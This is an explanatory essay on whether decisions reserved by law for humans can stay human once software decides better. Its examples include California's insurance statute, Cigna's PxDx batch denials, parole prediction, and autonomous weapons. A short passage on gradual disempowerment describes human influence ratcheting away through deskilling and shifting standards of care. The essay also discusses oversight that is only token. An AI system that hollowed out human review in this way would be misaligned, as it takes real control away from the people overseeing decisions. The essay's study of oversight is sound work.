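# Whether decisions reserved for humans can stay human once AI decides better

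## What it means to reserve a decision for a human

A reservation rule is a law, treaty, regulation or binding custom that requires a human to make a given kind of decision. Various jurisdictions have such rules for firing weapons, dismissing workers and refusing medical care. These rules used to determine only which human decides (a physician rather than a clerk, say), because only humans could make these decisions. Software now makes some of them, and it may come to do so more accurately, faster or more cheaply than the people they are reserved for.

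The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) sets one such rule for health insurers. Insurers check whether a treatment is medically necessary, a process called utilization review, and refuse to pay if they conclude that it is not. Under an older part of the same code section, no individual except a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request on medical grounds. Because a program is not an individual, it could be argued that this wording did not cover software. The 2024 text explicitly states that a software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make the determination by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software in the process,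 provided that it does not rely solely on group data and that regulators can inspect it. A health plan that wilfully breaks these rules commits a crime.

Suppose an insurer's software became better than its physicians at judging medical necessity. The statute would still apply, and the insurer would still need a physician to sign each denial. But the insurer would now have a reason to want the physician to agree with the software every time, and a patient who cares mostly about getting the right answer might want the same. How much the physician still decided would depend on what the physician did between receiving the recommendation and signing it.

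### Reservation rules and the "loop"

The phrase "human in the loop", which is common in discussions of this subject, describes how a process runs rather than what the law requires. A human is in the loop if the machine cannot act until a person approves each action, and on the loop if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation.

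A company can put a human in the loop when no law requires it, and a reservation rule can apply where no machine is involved. In the California case, an insurer could have a human in or on the loop and still break the statute. If software issued denials while a physician watched and cancelled the bad ones, the physician would be on the loop, but the insurer would be breaking the statute because the software would have done the denying. A physician who approved each denial with a click would be in the loop, but the insurer might still be in violation, since clicking is not the same as reviewing and considering.

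*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), a law-review article on real and apparent human control, uses a broader definition. It counts a human as in the loop whenever a machine does the first sorting of cases and a person has some meaningful influence over particular ones, even if only by moving a case up the queue. It excludes the people who wrote the code or designed the product, because they have no say in any particular person's case. The narrower definition, which requires a person to approve each action, is more useful here because many reservation rules depend on who takes the final step.

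### What it means for a machine to do better

One method outperforms another if it scores better on average, over many cases, on a measure agreed in advance. Psychologists who compare human and machine judgment usually contrast actuarial (or mechanical) methods with clinical judgment. An actuarial method combines the facts of a case by a fixed rule or statistical formula, while in clinical judgment an expert combines them in their head without a fixed rule.

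A decision-maker that is more accurate on average can still get a case wrong that a less accurate one would get right. Suppose a physician decides 900 of 1,000 insurance claims correctly and a program decides 950 correctly, where each claim has a known right answer. If both are wrong on the same 20 claims, the program alone is wrong on 30 and the physician alone is wrong on 80. Giving the work to the program yields 50 more correct answers, but it also gives 30 patients a wrong answer where the physician would have been right.

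A reviewer who could pick out those 30 claims and leave the rest alone would do better than either the program or the physician working separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, calls this synergy and treats it as the most demanding standard for oversight. It also cites studies in which overseers missed wrong outputs or introduced errors and biases of their own. In the example, a physician who overrides the program on the wrong claims starts to lose the benefit of the 80 that the program judged better.

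A claim that a machine outperforms people is only as good as the fit between what was measured and what the decision is for. Brennan-Marquez and his co-authors recount a case from the computer scientist Rich Caruana, in which a machine-learning system classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done better than others in the records because doctors had given them much better care. The system had found a true pattern in past outcomes, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed care would have put these patients in serious danger.

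As of 2026, AI systems outperform experts on some measured tasks and do worse than them on others. The supposition about the insurer's software is therefore a reasonable premise, but these results do not establish it for medical necessity or any other reserved decision.

### Survival in law, in form and in substance

A reserved decision can "stay human" in at least three senses: in law, if the rule reserving it still stands; in form, if a human still signs; and in substance, if the human's own judgment still changes outcomes.

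A decision can be reserved for humans in law but not in form. If a California insurer let its software send out denials with no physician involved, the statute would still be in force, but no physician would even be signing off, at least until the state imposed a penalty. After a repeal, an insurer might keep physicians' signatures on its letters because customers expect them, and the decision would then be reserved in form but not in law.

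The more common worry is that people will sign off on decisions without really making them, and American health insurance supplies a well-documented, though disputed, example. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The system compares claims with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for given illnesses, and flags those that don't match for denial. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Insurance laws and regulations in many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. That requirement remained in place, and the denial letters carried a doctor's signature.

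Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after patients had received care. In its later answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx is also not an example of a machine outperforming doctors, since ProPublica's account gives figures for what the list saved but none comparing its errors with those of doctors who read the file.

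One of the denied claims got a substantive human review only when it reached someone outside Cigna. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The reviewer's judgment changed the outcome, but few patients begin the appeals process that led to it. Cigna had estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

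Whether a signature is enough is now partly a question for the courts. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd, in Sacramento, let some of the patients suing Cigna pursue a claim that it had breached its duties to them. Courthouse News reported that he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a medical director evaluate the need for care. He ruled only on whether the case could proceed, not on what Cigna's doctors did. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

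### Apparent and actual involvement

Brennan-Marquez and his co-authors classify cases like this by whether a human is actually in the loop and whether one appears to be, and they name each of the four combinations.

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to have influence | Manifest humanity: a court hearing | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk who cannot depart from the script |
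| No human appears to have influence | Faux automation: a "self-driving" robot with a remote driver | Full automation: a lottery |

"Skeuomorphic" is a design term for an ornament left over from an older version of a thing, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera. Their example of skeuomorphic humanity is a motor-vehicle clerk who turns a driver away for having a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The driver sees a person and thinks a good argument might help, but it can't, because the clerk has no power to make an exception.

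Faux automation is the reverse, with the substance of human control but not the form. In 2019, small food-delivery robots on the Berkeley campus appeared to find their own way, but workers in Colombia were sending them directions every five to ten seconds. Nobody had reserved the steering for humans. Human judgment can therefore drive results even where no rule requires it and no outsider sees it.

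Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think a mismatch in either direction does two kinds of harm. It misleads the person affected about whom to argue with and deprives them of a real chance to contest the decision. It also leaves the public unable to debate properly whether it wants a kind of decision automated, if it cannot tell whether that has already happened. They also accept that a human face has other uses, for instance when someone has to be told he is dying. But wanting a person to deliver the news is different from wanting a person to make the decision, and a reservation rule concerns the decision.

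European data-protection authorities addressed the same problem in guidance from 2018. EU law gives people certain protections against decisions based solely on automated processing, and under the guidance a company cannot escape them by adding an employee who approves everything. The oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the person responsible for it needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

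American state legislators have been trying to write similar tests into insurance law, with varying success. An Arizona law requires a physician to conduct an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment", according to Fox News' *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials*. From January 2027, Utah will also require independent medical judgment and will forbid reviewers to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, as the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) explains. An Oklahoma bill would require a qualified human to review each determination, but would not require independent judgment or prohibit reliance on the AI's output, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). A reviewer who agreed with the software every time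 would therefore comply with the bill.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a human is really making the decision. The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the human departs from the AI's recommendation. But a low rate may come either from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it sufficiently, or from a careful reviewer working with a very good machine. A better test is whether anything about the case could have led the reviewer to a different answer. A doctor who never opens the file fails this test. Gaube and colleagues say the human needs enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to take it. They warn that people who have responsibility without the means to prevent harm provide only an illusion of control.

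Even that test may be too easy to pass. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that a system can shift an operator's attention and confidence while the operator remains responsible for the final decision. A physician might read the whole file and weigh it honestly, but still along the lines that the software's summary suggested. That seems to be more than a rubber stamp but a little less than the physician's own judgment, since a human's part in a decision can be more or less substantive.

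### Why reserve a decision, and four views of what follows

People give several kinds of reason for reserving a decision, and a machine that outperforms does not affect them equally.

- Accuracy: the human gets more cases right. Josh Becker, the state senator behind the California law, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history or needs.
- Legitimacy: people accept a decision, especially one that goes against them, if they can see that somebody reached it by a fair procedure.
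- Answerability: there should be a person who has to explain the decision. In California a denial sent to a doctor must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible.
- Dignity: it wrongs people to have a machine settle certain matters for them. Lisa Cutter, a sponsor of a similar Colorado law, used the word "inhumane" in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*.
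- Keeping human influence: people should hold on to decisions so that they keep a say in how their society runs, whatever happens in the single case.

Of the arguments for reserving a decision for a human, only the one based on accuracy fails outright if the machine turns out to be the better judge. A rule based on accuracy alone is therefore justified only until the machine judges better, though nobody may know when that will be. Most real rules have several justifications, and their sponsors seldom say how much each one matters.

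Four views follow on what will or should happen to these rules. The first is that whoever decides better should make the decision, even if it is now reserved for a human. This view draws on the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found in the 1950s that simple formulas generally predicted at least as well as clinicians. Alan Muney, who helped create PxDx, makes a related business argument that manually reviewing every rejection is inefficient and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. The second, opposing view is that some decisions should stay human even if machines are better at them. Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson take this position, arguing that equality requires a decider who could in principle stand in the affected person's place.

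The other two views are predictions. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, expect that reserved decisions will gradually stop being human. They expect this to happen through a ratchet, a series of steps that are each easy to take and hard to reverse. One such step is deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability because a machine does most of the work. Another is a shift in the standard of care, the conduct a court expects of a competent professional. Once competent professionals follow the machine, anyone who departs from it risks being found negligent. The opposing view is that institutions can keep reserved decisions human. Legislators in Arizona and Utah act on this view, and Gaube and colleagues come close to it when they treat effective oversight as something that organisations can design, staff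 and test. The strongest tool institutions have is entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law.

Two of these views concern what ought to happen and two concern what will happen, so a person can consistently hold one of each. For example, someone might think a physician should decide on medical necessity however good the software gets, but expect that in twenty years the physician will only sign the software's decisions.

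## The view that reserved decisions should give way to the better decider

Some legal scholars and psychologists think that a reservation rule should go once a machine makes the decision better. If the insurer's software judged medical necessity more accurately than its physicians, they would object to the law that still required the physician. Their argument has four steps:

1. A decision about someone's health, freedom or income exists to serve the people it affects.
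2. Wrong decisions harm those people.
3. The machine makes fewer wrong decisions than the human.
4. A rule that keeps the human therefore causes harm that the machine would have avoided.

Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 coverage decisions a year, and its physicians get 8,000 of them wrong while its software would get 5,000 wrong. Reserving the decisions for physicians then leads to 3,000 more errors a year than letting the software decide. This is a net figure, because the software would also get some cases wrong that a physician would have got right. An insurer that ran the software alongside its physicians, and later learned the right answers, could list by name the people whose cases only the physicians got wrong and those whose cases only the software got wrong.

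The error rates are invented, but the number of decisions is modest by government standards. The US Social Security Administration handles as many as 2.5 million disability claims a year (Coglianese, 2021, *Administrative Law in the Automated State*). The same gap there would mean up to 75,000 avoidable errors.

Something like this seems to have happened in Flint, Michigan. According to Huq's 2020 law-review article *A Right to a Human Decision*, the city had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave up the tool under community pressure and went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

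### Who has to justify themselves

The psychologists Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, put the burden of proof on whoever prefers the less accurate method. By their count, researchers had compared formulas with experts almost 140 times, and very few of the results favoured the experts (later meta-analyses largely agree). They conclude that there is no reason to avoid statistical methods where these have proved superior. An expert who wants to keep judging each person separately, by intuition, would need to show what this adds.

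Their main example is parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers met 1,035 prisoners in 1977 and 1978, and the parole board made a final decision on 743 of them, following the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case. The interviewers also rated how likely each prisoner was to reoffend. At a one-year follow-up, these ratings had essentially no predictive value. Their highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22. Dawes and his co-authors admit that this is a weak prediction, but the interviewers did worse even though they also had the prisoners' records.

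People often object that formulas are dehumanizing, and the psychology department at the University of Oregon faced this objection when it began to screen applicants by grades and test scores. Dawes had found that a formula predicted success in graduate school better than the admissions committee did. A cut-off would also have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. When he tried the cut-off on the next year's applicants, he told his colleagues that they would see only those who had passed, but he secretly included some who had failed and had other strengths. His colleagues rated none of these highly enough to have a chance of admission. The department later told potential applicants the formula and their odds, which the professors thought was more ethical than taking a $25 fee from people who had no chance.

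Dawes and colleagues report that letting experts see and correct the formula's answer, an obvious compromise, produced worse results than the formula alone in the few settings where researchers had tried it. In one experiment, participants had to pick which of two baseball players had won an award, and learned that a simple rule gave the right answer 70% of the time. They would have done better by always following it. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less.

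Legislators can make a similar mistake. *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, describes a "MABA-MABA trap" (for "men are better at, machines are better at"), in which policymakers respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a human to the process, even though the human may not supply what the machine lacks.

### A right to a better decision

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, turns this into a claim about legal rights. He considers whether accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning or wider social effects could justify a general right to a human decision, and concludes that none of them can. He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Under this right, the tool must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality,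 though he leaves open what those three values would require in detail. His use of "well-calibrated" is broader than the statistical one, which means that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Under such a right, someone wrongly refused a welfare payment could go to court to get the software corrected, whereas a right to a human decision would entitle them only to have an official decide. Huq confines his argument to government decisions that officials make in large numbers and that have good historical data, such as those on bail and welfare. He also thinks that many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed, so his argument does not justify replacing officials with software regardless of its quality.

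Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reads Huq as defending a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he writes that calls for human decisions may eventually fade, and that people may in some cases demand machine decisions as a right. He points out that claimants can wait years for a human ruling, and that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. The eBay comparison is weak evidence, since frequent customers probably have more disputes and would be more likely to return anyway. Coglianese also worries that an automated government could lack empathy, and wants people to still be able to talk to a human official.

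Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. She starts from the puzzle that lawmakers are most eager to require a human where the stakes are highest, even though human error does the most damage there. In 2023, for example, California's legislature passed a bill requiring a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. The governor vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. An existing aviation rule takes the opposite approach, allowing aircraft to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

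Lobel attributes the puzzle partly to a double standard, in which people judge AI by its failures without asking how often humans fail. She wants lawmakers to compare humans and AI on performance, scale and access, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. This seems right, if incomplete. High stakes can't settle who should decide, because they make both human and machine errors more harmful. But Lobel doesn't always make the comparison herself. She cites a government figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, which doesn't show how many crashes self-driving vehicles would cause.

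She also mentions experiments in which patients would accept worse health care to have a human decide, and treats this as an irrational bias that current law encourages. But the argument began with the premise that decisions exist to serve the people they affect. If those people knowingly prefer a human, an error count leaves out something they care about. Huq replies that the preference may come from habit, and that the next generation may find machine decisions ordinary. That may be true, but it gives little reason to overrule the patients who have the preference now.

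### Who chooses the measure

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the usual way of comparing formulas with experts almost guarantees that the formula wins. Someone chooses a scoring function S in advance, scores each prediction p against the actual outcome y, and takes the average over N people:

S_avg = (1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

If 70 of 100 prisoners with identical records will reoffend, a formula that predicts reoffending for all of them is right 70 times. A psychiatrist with only the same records can't tell which 70 will reoffend. If she predicts reoffending for 80 prisoners, she will on average be right about 56 of those 80 and 6 of the other 20, or 62 in total. She can beat the formula only if she knows something that isn't in the records. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the rules of evaluation determine which method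 is best.

Meehl had considered experts who know something the formula leaves out. His example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A clinician who notices the leg will rightly ignore the formula, but Meehl thought we should still count how often such clinicians are right. Recht concedes that it is hard to see how else to compare two decision-makers. Recht's proof also assumes that both sides have the same information, but the Pennsylvania interviewers and the Oregon committee had more than the formulas did and still did worse. So the scoring alone does not explain the experts' poor record.

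Recht's point is more damaging when people disagree about how to score decisions. Suppose the physicians' 8,000 errors are 3,000 wrongful denials and 5,000 wrongful approvals, while the software's 5,000 are 4,000 wrongful denials and 1,000 wrongful approvals. The software makes 3,000 fewer errors, but it wrongly refuses care to 1,000 more patients. An insurer that counts every error equally would call the software an improvement, but many patients would disagree.

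Coglianese's partial answer is that an algorithm needs a goal stated in precise mathematical terms, whereas a physician's sense of how bad each error is may never be written down. An outsider could read the algorithm's goal and object to it, but only if the insurer has to disclose it.

### Averages and individuals

Even with an agreed measure, a patient might object that an average doesn't tell her what will happen in her own case. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this objection in 1942. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because his future depends on the pattern of his own life. Recht contrasts this with the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's reply that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be useless too.

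Hill's reply shows that experts also rely on averages, though it doesn't show that an average is all a person can ask for. A better argument is that someone who knows nothing special about her own case should prefer a 5% risk of error to an 8% one. Huq describes similar reasoning in American constitutional law, which requires procedures that keep the risk of error acceptably low over many cases but does not promise each person a correct result.

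This argument fails for people who know they belong to a group for which the machine performs badly. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 patients have rare diseases, and the software gets 14% of their cases wrong and 4% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is still 5%. If the physicians get 8% of cases wrong in each group, the software makes 1,400 errors on the patients with rare diseases where the physicians would make 800, so those patients would be right to want a physician.

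Huq takes uneven errors seriously, especially when they follow lines such as race, but he argues that human deciders can distribute errors just as unevenly and make more of them. That is not so in this example, where returning decisions to physicians would help the patients with rare diseases. Sending only those cases to physicians and leaving the rest to the software would be better still. Anyone who holds this view consistently should accept that arrangement, because physicians are the better deciders for those patients.

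### Decisions that are not only predictions

Huq excludes two kinds of decision from his proposal. The first is decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict. If no good measure of job performance exists, for example, he thinks employers should not use machines to evaluate their workers. The second is decisions that involve moral judgment, which he thought in 2020 that machines would be unable to handle for the foreseeable future. AI has changed a great deal since then, but however good the software becomes, it can outperform people only on a measure agreed in advance, and people who disagree about values have no agreed answers to score it against.

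Many reserved decisions combine prediction with a value choice. A formula might estimate that a prisoner has a 25% chance of reoffending, but it can't establish whether 25% is low enough for release. Fairness raises the same problem. The common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, as Huq notes, so somebody has to choose which one matters.

Holders of this view can still leave the value choice to humans. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk, and the formula could estimate the risk in each case. Coglianese thinks automation might even push legislators to state their goals more clearly. But a few people would then make the value choice once for everyone, and no parole board could weigh it again for a particular prisoner.

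This matters more when a decision is mostly prediction. The US Veterans Administration adopted software to identify veterans at high risk of suicide. That task is almost entirely prediction, and one of the agency's psychiatrists told a reporter that trained experts were "no good at it". Huq accepts that many questions in civil and criminal courts have a moral component, so his argument would leave much of the work of judges and juries to humans.

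### Better in tests and better in use

A machine that does better than people on past cases may still do worse when it starts making decisions. One reason is that past decisions affect the outcomes used to test it. The Pennsylvania follow-up covered only prisoners whom the board had released, so it couldn't show how the others would have behaved. In a study of violence on a psychiatric ward, clinicians' warnings may have looked wrong because staff took precautions with the patients they thought dangerous.

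Dawes and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities, but object that critics need a new explanation for each study and have no data to support it. That is a reasonable defence of the general finding, but it is less useful to a regulator deciding whether a particular product is safe, because that product could have the flaw that most of the others lacked.

Critics also say that formulas are too rigid to keep up when circumstances change. Dawes and colleagues reply that people can update a formula as results come in, while clinicians rarely check what happened to their patients years later. Coglianese wants agencies to test and validate their systems before relying on them, and to audit them repeatedly afterwards. If lawmakers took these conditions seriously, they would lift a reservation rule only for a particular tool doing a particular job, and restore it if the tool became worse than the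 people it replaced. Restoring the rule would work only if there were still people able to do the job.

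## The view that some decisions should stay human even if machines are better

Some people think humans should keep making certain decisions no matter how good machines become. One way to test their reasons is to imagine a machine that never makes mistakes, because any reason that depends on humans having better judgment would no longer apply.

Suppose a machine could predict with perfect accuracy whether a prisoner would commit a violent crime within five years of release. (No such machine exists, and it may be impossible to build one.) Suppose also that 1,000 prisoners apply for parole in a year and 200 of them would commit such a crime. Without the machine, the parole board releases 60 of those 200 and keeps 140 of the other 800 in prison. Leaving the decision to the board therefore leads to at least 60 violent crimes that using the machine would have prevented, and keeps 140 people in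 prison who would not have committed one. Anyone who still wants the board to decide needs a reason that outweighs these harms.

### Answerability

An answerable official has to explain a decision and can be blamed if it was wrong. This appeals partly because it helps to catch errors. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. But a machine that never erred would not have flagged her. In the parole case, every refused prisoner who persuaded the board that the machine was wrong about him would go on to commit a violent crime.

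Huq doubts that human review is a good way to catch errors, even when the machine is imperfect. People with bad cases will appeal along with people who have good ones, money and education may affect who appeals, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell honest appeals from dishonest ones.

A prisoner might still want to know why the state refused him, and critics often say that machines are too complex for their decisions to be explained. Huq objects that human decisions are hard to explain too. Scientists have no accepted theory of how the brain produces decisions, and people often can't explain their own. With a machine, investigators can at least change one fact in the case and see whether the answer changes. Huq adds that officials make many decisions without giving reasons, as the US Supreme Court usually does when it declines to hear a case.

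But explaining a decision is different from taking responsibility for it. With a full account of the machine's calculations, the prisoner could see how it reached its prediction, but nobody would have to defend keeping him in prison. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A government could close much of the gap by making a named official answerable for using the machine. The official could explain why the state detains people who will commit violent crimes and why it trusts the prediction. A board member probably couldn't tell the prisoner much more. Answerability is therefore a good reason to make a human responsible, but a weaker reason to have that human decide each case.

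### Role reversibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be liable to be judged themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors know they could one day be defendants, so when they convict someone they are applying a process that could be applied to them. In that sense, citizens are ruling themselves. Machines can't be put on trial, and on this view they shouldn't serve as jurors or judges until they can be.

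This argument does not depend on machines making mistakes, but it fits parole less well than it fits juries. Parole boards often consist of appointed officials, who are probably much less likely to go to prison than the people whose cases they hear. Role reversibility is easy to satisfy if a remote possibility of imprisonment is enough, but it may then do little to shape how the board judges. Many existing boards already fail to meet the requirement if the risk has to be a real one.

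Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. We may want human judges to be subject to their own rules, for instance, so that they have a reason not to make the rules too harsh. A machine that gained nothing from harshness might not need that restraint. Someone could reply that self-government is valuable apart from its results. For example, people with a wise and impartial foreign ruler might be governed well, but they would not be governing themselves. Whether the objection succeeds depends mostly on which account of role reversibility's value is right.

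Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later connected the idea to mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023). They argue that role reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Huq had already rejected mercy as a basis for a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. He also notes that it has become rare even in criminal justice. Huq's objection is a good answer to a prisoner who demands mercy as a right, but a legislature might still want to give parole decisions to people who are capable of mercy.

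A machine that predicted violence perfectly would make some acts of mercy harder to defend. If the board released a man out of compassion, knowing that he would attack someone, the victim would suffer for the board's mercy. Mercy is easier to defend when a prisoner is no danger to anyone but the law still requires him to serve several more years as punishment. A prediction about violence can't settle whether to excuse him from those years.

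### Dignity and the decision to kill

People who appeal to dignity object even to correct machine decisions, most often decisions to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has urged states since 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly on ethical grounds. Governments have been discussing a treaty. A common argument for such a ban is that killing someone treats them as an object if no human considered whether that particular person should die. The argument would apply equally to a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

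Huq is wary of the word "dignity", which has at least five meanings in the opinions of the US Supreme Court alone. He also argues that human deciders can be worse for people's dignity than machines. Courts and welfare offices often rush through large numbers of cases. The people whose cases they decide may have to hear a powerful stranger discuss their failings in public, and the stranger may dislike them. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. A prisoner might prefer a machine's decision to another parole hearing for the same reason.

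This is a reasonable point about welfare and perhaps about parole, but it supports giving people a choice rather than having a machine decide every case. It matters little for decisions to kill, where humiliation is not the main concern and the target doesn't get to choose.

In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. The court held that this treated people as objects and deprived them of their rights. The ruling supports the idea that some killings violate dignity whatever their benefits. But human officials would have made the decision to shoot, so the ruling also implies that having a human decide is not enough to respect dignity.

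Ordinary warfare raises a similar problem. An artillery crew that fires at a position several miles away does not consider each person who will die there. If dignity requires individual consideration, much of what armies already do violates it. One could answer that the crew, unlike a machine, can refuse to fire. That difference is real, but relying on it makes the argument depend on the human's freedom to refuse rather than on any consideration the target receives.

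If soldiers make mistakes that the weapon would not, keeping the decision human also means more civilians die. Supporters of a ban could accept these deaths, or argue that real weapons are nowhere near accurate enough to prevent them. If the weapon is perfect, they can give only the first answer.

Huq is more sympathetic to another reason for keeping humans involved in drone strikes. Full automation would make each strike cheaper, so a government might carry out more of them. If keeping a human role limited the number of strikes without seriously harming the war effort, he thinks there could plausibly be an obligation to keep it. This reason applies even to a weapon that never errs, because the concern is how many people the government kills.

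### Democratic authority over value choices

Somebody had to decide that the parole machine would predict violent crime rather than all crime, and over five years rather than ten. Ji points out that turning a person's need into a predicted cost, or their merit into a score, involves value judgments as well as technical ones.

Perfectly accurate predictions would spare the parole board from deciding whether a 25% risk of reoffending is acceptable. Someone would still have to decide whether a man who will certainly get into one bar fight should spend another four years in prison, and how much weight to give his earlier victim's wishes. In a democracy, these value choices belong to citizens and the people they elect. That would remain true even if a machine gave excellent moral advice, just as voters keep their votes even when economists could choose better policies.

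Huq would also keep ethical decisions away from machines, but he disagrees about when humans need to make them. He argues that designers can build reasons into a machine in advance, and that these reasons then apply to everyone and are harder to bend in a particular case. He contrasts this with federal sentencing after 2005, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the sentencing guidelines were no longer binding. Differences between judges increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

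However, Huq also describes a disadvantage of deciding everything in advance. A machine needs an exact goal, whereas a human board can work with a vague law, adapt it to unforeseen cases, and second-guess the legislature. He thinks other parts of the political system could make these corrections instead. For instance, a legislature could review the machine's goal every year. That might be enough for common cases like the bar fight, but it would come too late for a prisoner with an unusual case. So this ground gives humans authority over the machine's purpose, and perhaps over exceptional cases, but it does not require them to decide every case.

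### Keeping institutions dependent on people

The last reason to keep some decisions human is that institutions respond to people partly because they need people to do their work, though whether this is true is an empirical question. If a government ordered the parole board to keep its political opponents in prison, the members could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If a machine replaced the board and the government controlled it, the government could have it predict who would join a protest instead of who would commit a violent crime. Perfectly accurate predictions of this kind would be more dangerous than unreliable ones, so this reason may get stronger as machines improve.

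Huq shares the worry about power, because machine learning needs data and computing resources that governments and large organizations are most likely to have. But he doubts that a right to a human decision would help much. Criminal defendants in the US have had extensive procedural rights for half a century, but the state has often found other ways to get what it wants. Internet users have rights over their personal data but give them up for small rewards. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly.

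These examples count against rights that individuals have to invoke, but not all reservation rules work that way. The California insurance law requires a physician to make the decision whether or not the patient asks for one, so an insurer can't avoid the requirement by persuading patients to waive it.

This argument is weak in a different way, because it gives little reason to keep any single decision human. If a machine decided one parole case, the government would depend on people almost exactly as much as before, while an error by a human board would harm one prisoner or one victim. The argument is stronger for whole occupations, particularly ones such as policing and soldiering, where mass refusal could stop a government from doing something terrible. It is less clear that the argument applies to insurance claims.

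### Whether people want a human to decide

The legitimacy of a decision depends partly on whether people accept it, so their preferences matter too. Recent surveys show considerable support for human deciders, but they don't show how much of that support would remain if people knew the machine was more accurate.

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each participant considered one of four kinds of decision (health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages) and rated how acceptable it would be for a human or an automated system to make it. Participants preferred humans in three of the four. They valued human judgment, understanding of context and the ability to consider things that are hard to quantify, so many may have preferred a human because they expected a human to decide better. The title's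 point that people can change is an example of this, since a perfect machine would already have predicted which prisoners would change.

A survey in *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for AI that reasons more like humans, controlled for accuracy by asking participants to assume that several AI systems were equally accurate. Even then, 86.6% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the one that reasoned like a human. This suggests that people care about how a decision is made as well as whether it is right. But the survey didn't compare AI systems with a person, and people who can imagine one such situation may not prefer human-like reasoning in most cases.

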